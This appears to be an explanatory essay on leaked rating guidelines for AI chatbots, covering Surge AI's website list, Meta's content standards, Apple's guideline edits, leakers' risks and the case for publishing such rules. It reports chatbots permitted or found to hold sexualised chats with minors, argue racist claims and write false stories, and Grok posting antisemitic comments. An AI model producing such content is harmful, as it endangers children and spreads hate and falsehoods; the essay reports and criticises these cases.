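### Surge AI's list of websites

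Surge AI made the same mistake as Scale. Besides its safety guide, it left files about its work for Anthropic on Google Drive, where anyone with the link could open them. One was a spreadsheet of websites that gig workers could or couldn't use while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's AI, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, which reproduces part of a Business Insider report. The workers were meant to make the AI sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately.

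Surge allowed workers to use sources including Bloomberg, Harvard University, the Mayo Clinic and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and barred *The New York Times* and Reddit. Such a list can affect what the model learns, even though it doesn't tell raters which answers to reward. A worker writing about ginger tea and chemotherapy could take facts from the Mayo Clinic, but not from a patient on Reddit who had tried the tea.

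Surge may have barred sites because it thought them unreliable or because it feared legal trouble. Legal concerns don't fully explain its choices, since many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the investment research company Morningstar were all on the permitted list, and told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their data.

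Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet without Anthropic's involvement. It also said that it had only learned of the spreadsheet that day and couldn't validate the contents. Surge declined to comment on who had created the spreadsheet. After Business Insider contacted Surge, the company locked the files and said it was looking into the matter.

If Anthropic's account is right, a vendor was giving workers rules that Anthropic had never seen, and the spreadsheet is poor evidence of what Anthropic wanted. It is still evidence of how workers prepared material for Anthropic's models. Anthropic could have asked to see the instructions.

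### Meta's content standards

The best-known leak is a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Jeff Horwitz's Reuters report *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (14 August 2025) described more than 200 pages of rules for the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's staff and contractors were supposed to use the rules to decide what to accept from a chatbot when building and training it. The document listed legal, public policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist, among its approvers.

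Under these rules, a chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and praise the child's attractiveness, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta also banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race, so a chatbot could argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also write a false story that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added that the story was untrue.

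Stricter rules barred the assistant from encouraging people to break the law and from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice with words such as "I recommend". A rater who looked only for those words might approve an answer that gave a wrong dose but began "the usual amount is".

Meta gave raters contrasting examples of acceptable and unacceptable images. If someone asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless, the model could instead produce one of her holding an enormous fish, which Meta printed beside an unacceptable picture. In response to "kids fighting", the model could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not one girl impaling another. Raters could apply such pairs quickly even if they disagreed with Meta's limits.

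Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how platforms regulate speech, told Horwitz she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She pointed out that a platform producing troubling content itself is different from a platform letting a user post it.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Other passages Reuters raised stayed the same. Meta had no comment on the examples about race and the royal family, and wouldn't provide the revised document.

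Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day and demanded documents about the policies, PPC Land reports. Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots in 2023, objected that Meta hadn't revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Meta had removed the passages on children before the story appeared, but his complaint is fair because the company had approved those passages and removed them only after Reuters asked questions.

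Meta then said it would restrict teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity, and limit their access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". A spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes", according to The Decoder (2025).

The public learned more about the revised rules through another leak. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, Business Insider had by late September obtained guidelines that contractors were reportedly using to train the chatbots. TechBriefly (2025) reports that the new rules bar content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and advice about intimacy if the user is a minor.

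### Apple's changes after the 2024 election

Politico compared two versions of Apple's guidelines. Contractors used the first from 2024 until early 2025, and Apple issued the second in March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. The guidelines were for about 200 people in Barcelona who rate answers for Apple through a vendor, Transperfect.

9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes around DEI, vaccines* summarises the differences. Apple had removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". Its list of sensitive topics already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights, and it had added vaccines, elections, Gaza, Taiwan, and diversity, equity and inclusion policies, among others. It also gave raters more detailed guidance on questions about Trump, but didn't change how the model should behave towards him.

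Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach "completely false", but didn't dispute the specific edits. Transperfect's president, Phil Shawe, also denied the claims, without specifying which ones. He said the company had received more than 70 updates over the past year and that none had changed any policy. AppleInsider argued that Politico had made a routine update look political.

The edits are real, but they don't show why Apple made them. A company might add diversity policies to a list of sensitive topics to please Trump, or because it had noticed its model answering questions about them badly. The addition also doesn't show whether Apple wanted the answers to be more conservative, more liberal or only more careful. Removing a section on systemic racism is more suggestive, because it takes away guidance. But Apple may have moved some of that guidance elsewhere, and checking would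 require both full documents.

Shawe's figure of 70 updates, about one every five days, supports his claim that revisions were routine. Two versions therefore show little of the revision history, and some of the differences Politico found may have accumulated in small steps before the election.

The most recent major case is Project Lily. OpenAI acknowledged that contractors can see sensitive details in users' conversations despite its attempts to filter them out, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers. Both replies concern users' privacy. Cox doesn't report any changes to the guides as a result of the leak.

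### How to read a leaked guide

The best confirmation that a leaked guide is genuine comes from the company, as in Meta's case, though workers can also provide it. xAI never replied to Business Insider, but several workers independently described the same document and how new tutors used it. Even a genuine guide can mislead people if someone changed it after the company wrote it, so readers of an editable Google Doc should also check its revision history.

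A leaked document is easier to interpret if you know when the company wrote it, which version leaked, and whether raters were still using it. The date of the last edit doesn't show whether it was in use, because a company can update a file without using it. Raters can usually remember whether they had to follow a guide, and they can also say whether a later message from a manager overrode it.

The reader should then find out who wrote the rules and for whom, because a vendor's name on the first page doesn't show how much the client was involved. The client may have dictated every line, approved the vendor's draft, or never seen the rules. Anthropic says it never saw the website list.

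Finally, the ratings may have been for training or only for testing. Someone who had only OpenAI's instructions for testing InstructGPT, for example, would have got its training priorities backwards. Apple said it trains its own models and works with vendors to evaluate them. If Transperfect's raters only test the models, a change to their guidelines affects users only when Apple acts on the results.

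The cause of a chatbot's behaviour may also lie outside the rating instructions. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had just changed Grok's system instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks that Grok's training probably played a role as well. But the tutors' document can't explain the timing, because xAI had been using it for months.

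### What the Meta leak supports

Meta confirmed that its document was authentic. There was also no outside client whose wishes a vendor might have misunderstood. The rules seem to have been in force until August 2025, when Meta removed some of them, but Horwitz's report doesn't establish when Meta adopted them or whether earlier versions had the same examples.

Stone's reply makes it harder to tell which rules were in force. He said Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualises minors, so the examples contradicted the policy. A contractor who had both would have had to choose between them, and most people trust a worked example over a general statement. Meta's policy may therefore have been stricter than the rules its contractors applied.

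The standards governed both training and product design, but they defined what was acceptable, and Meta wrote in them that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That distinction greatly affects what the model learns. In an example with invented numbers, a model asked for the false story about the royal writes it, with a disclaimer, in 20% of conversations and refuses in the rest. Raters compare the two kinds of answer, and β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.5.

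When a rule only permits something, the outcome depends on raters' preferences and on what the model was already doing. If raters treat both answers as acceptable and choose between them at random, the reward gap is zero and the model keeps writing the story 20% of the time. If they choose the story in 60% of comparisons because the user asked for it, the figure rises to 36%. If Meta had banned such stories and raters had followed the ban in 80% of comparisons, the figure would have fallen to about 1.5%.

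The same reasoning applies to romantic conversations with children. The leak supports some of the claims that people might make about them much better than others:

| Claim | Support from the leaked document |
|---|---|
| Meta's written rules allowed these conversations | Strong, because Meta confirmed the document |
| Meta wanted its chatbots to have them | Weak, because "acceptable" didn't mean desirable |
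| Meta's chatbots had them | None without other evidence |
| The rule caused the chatbots to have them | Unproven, though the rule removed a reason for raters to object |
| The chatbots still have them | None, because Meta has since changed the rules and restricted access |

Other evidence supported the third claim. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted or engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers, and Stone admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The two reports together are more damaging than either alone because, given the document, Meta can't argue that every such conversation broke its written rules.

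Deleting the passages wouldn't have changed any chatbot until Meta collected new ratings and trained on them. Restricting which characters teenagers can talk to works much faster, which may be why Meta did that first.

### What workers risk by talking

Workers who leak a guide usually break their non-disclosure agreement, which can bar them from discussing the work outside the platform, as Dias reports. xAI staff asked Business Insider for anonymity because they feared for their careers.

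The clearest account of a search for leakers comes from Sama's office in Nairobi, though it concerns recordings of users, not rating instructions. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses captured intimate footage and that people had little information about what happened to it. A former worker, whom Arends calls Grace, said Meta cleared all the work from the queues around midnight on the day of the story. Sama then began looking for people who could have talked. Grace remembered its message as "if we find you, we are going to deal with you".

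In April, Sama announced that it was making more than 1,000 people redundant after Meta ended its engagement in Nairobi. Grace said Sama had told workers that the exposé was the reason. In its press release, Sama mentioned complying with Kenya's Employment Act, and neither company responded to Arends, so we have only the workers' account of the motive. If it is right, hundreds of people who had not talked to reporters lost their jobs along with any who had, and every rater who heard about it would have a reason to discourage colleagues from talking.

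There is no comparable account of a company trying to find the source of a leaked rating guide. The OpenAI contractors in Cox's second report lost their work for using AI, not for speaking to him.

### Should the instructions be secret?

In their published replies to these leaks, none of the companies explained why rating instructions need to be secret, though there are reasonable arguments for secrecy. Scale mentioned protecting confidential information, and Surge said it restricts documents where possible, but neither gave a reason that applies to the rules themselves.

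One reason to keep instructions secret is that good ones cost money to develop, and a rival could copy them for nothing. Trent Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that companies will invest less in expert training data if others can take it without paying. This argument is much more convincing for data than for rules. A company that read xAI's ten principles would still have to find tutors, write prompts and collect thousands of ratings. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have suffered from publishing its InstructGPT instructions.

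Google has a better case for protecting the Bard manuals, since they described what its chatbot did badly. A competitor could use those weaknesses in its advertising or concentrate on them. But a company can remove those descriptions and publish the rules.

Another argument for secrecy is that people would use the rules to get around them. Anyone who knew that Meta's assistant would write a false story with a disclaimer could ask for one and delete the disclaimer. But a user could discover this in a few minutes by asking, so secrecy gives little protection. Publication may be a good way to find out which rules work only while nobody knows about them. Detailed guidance on weapons or self-harm is different, because even a partial description of where refusals begin could save a dangerous person time.

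Google's experience with search is some evidence that companies can tolerate publishing their rating instructions. Google has published the full guidelines for its search raters since 2015, even though website owners have a strong financial reason to exploit them. The comparison is imperfect because Google says those ratings don't directly affect a site's position in search results, while a chatbot rater's choice may be used directly in training.

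A company could also argue that secrecy protects raters. People angry about a chatbot's politics might harass the workers who rated its answers, especially if a guide names their office. That is a good reason to remove names and locations, but not to hide the rule on what counts as bias. Scale's files also show that a company can treat its instructions as confidential and still fail to protect its raters.

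The hardest objection to answer is that publishing the instructions would make them worse. A useful guide to hate speech needs some hateful examples, which look bad when the press quotes them. Lawyers and publicists might replace these examples with vague statements, leaving managers to explain the real rules in chat messages. Raters would then have less guidance, and outsiders would be reading a document that nobody used. Google's first public version of its search guidelines shows that this can happen, since it left out most of the real examples.

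Readers can tell the difference between printing an offensive example and approving of it. Meta drew criticism because it had marked its examples as acceptable. The same sentences would have received much less coverage if Meta had labeled them as violations.

The first argument for publishing rating instructions is that they are useful. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, understands why Meta kept its standards confidential, but calls documents like them some of the best available documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave. That is right as long as readers don't treat expected behavior as certain. A parent who had read Meta's rules in 2024 couldn't have predicted what a particular chatbot would write to a child, but would have known that Meta's raters had no clear instruction to stop it.

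Publication also gives outsiders a chance to notice mistakes. Several departments approved Meta's standards, and the passages about children remained until a reporter asked about them. Anthropic, a client of Surge, said it learned about Surge's website list from a journalist, so publishing the list would have informed Anthropic as well as the public.

Raters also have a claim to know more about their work. Dias cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation which found that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military. A person might rate answers about ginger tea for almost any client but refuse military work, and can't make that choice without knowing who the client is. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told Dias that all workers should know whom their work is for and how much profit it generates. A company could tell its raters who the client is without publishing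 anything.

Leaks are a poor way to get these benefits. They reveal only the version that someone left publicly accessible or was brave enough to copy, and they put most of the risk on people who can lose their income overnight. A developer could instead publish its general rules, with version numbers and dates, hold back only passages that would help someone cause serious harm, and let raters discuss the published parts freely. Workers would then need to break a confidentiality agreement only to show that the company was using different rules from the ones it had published.
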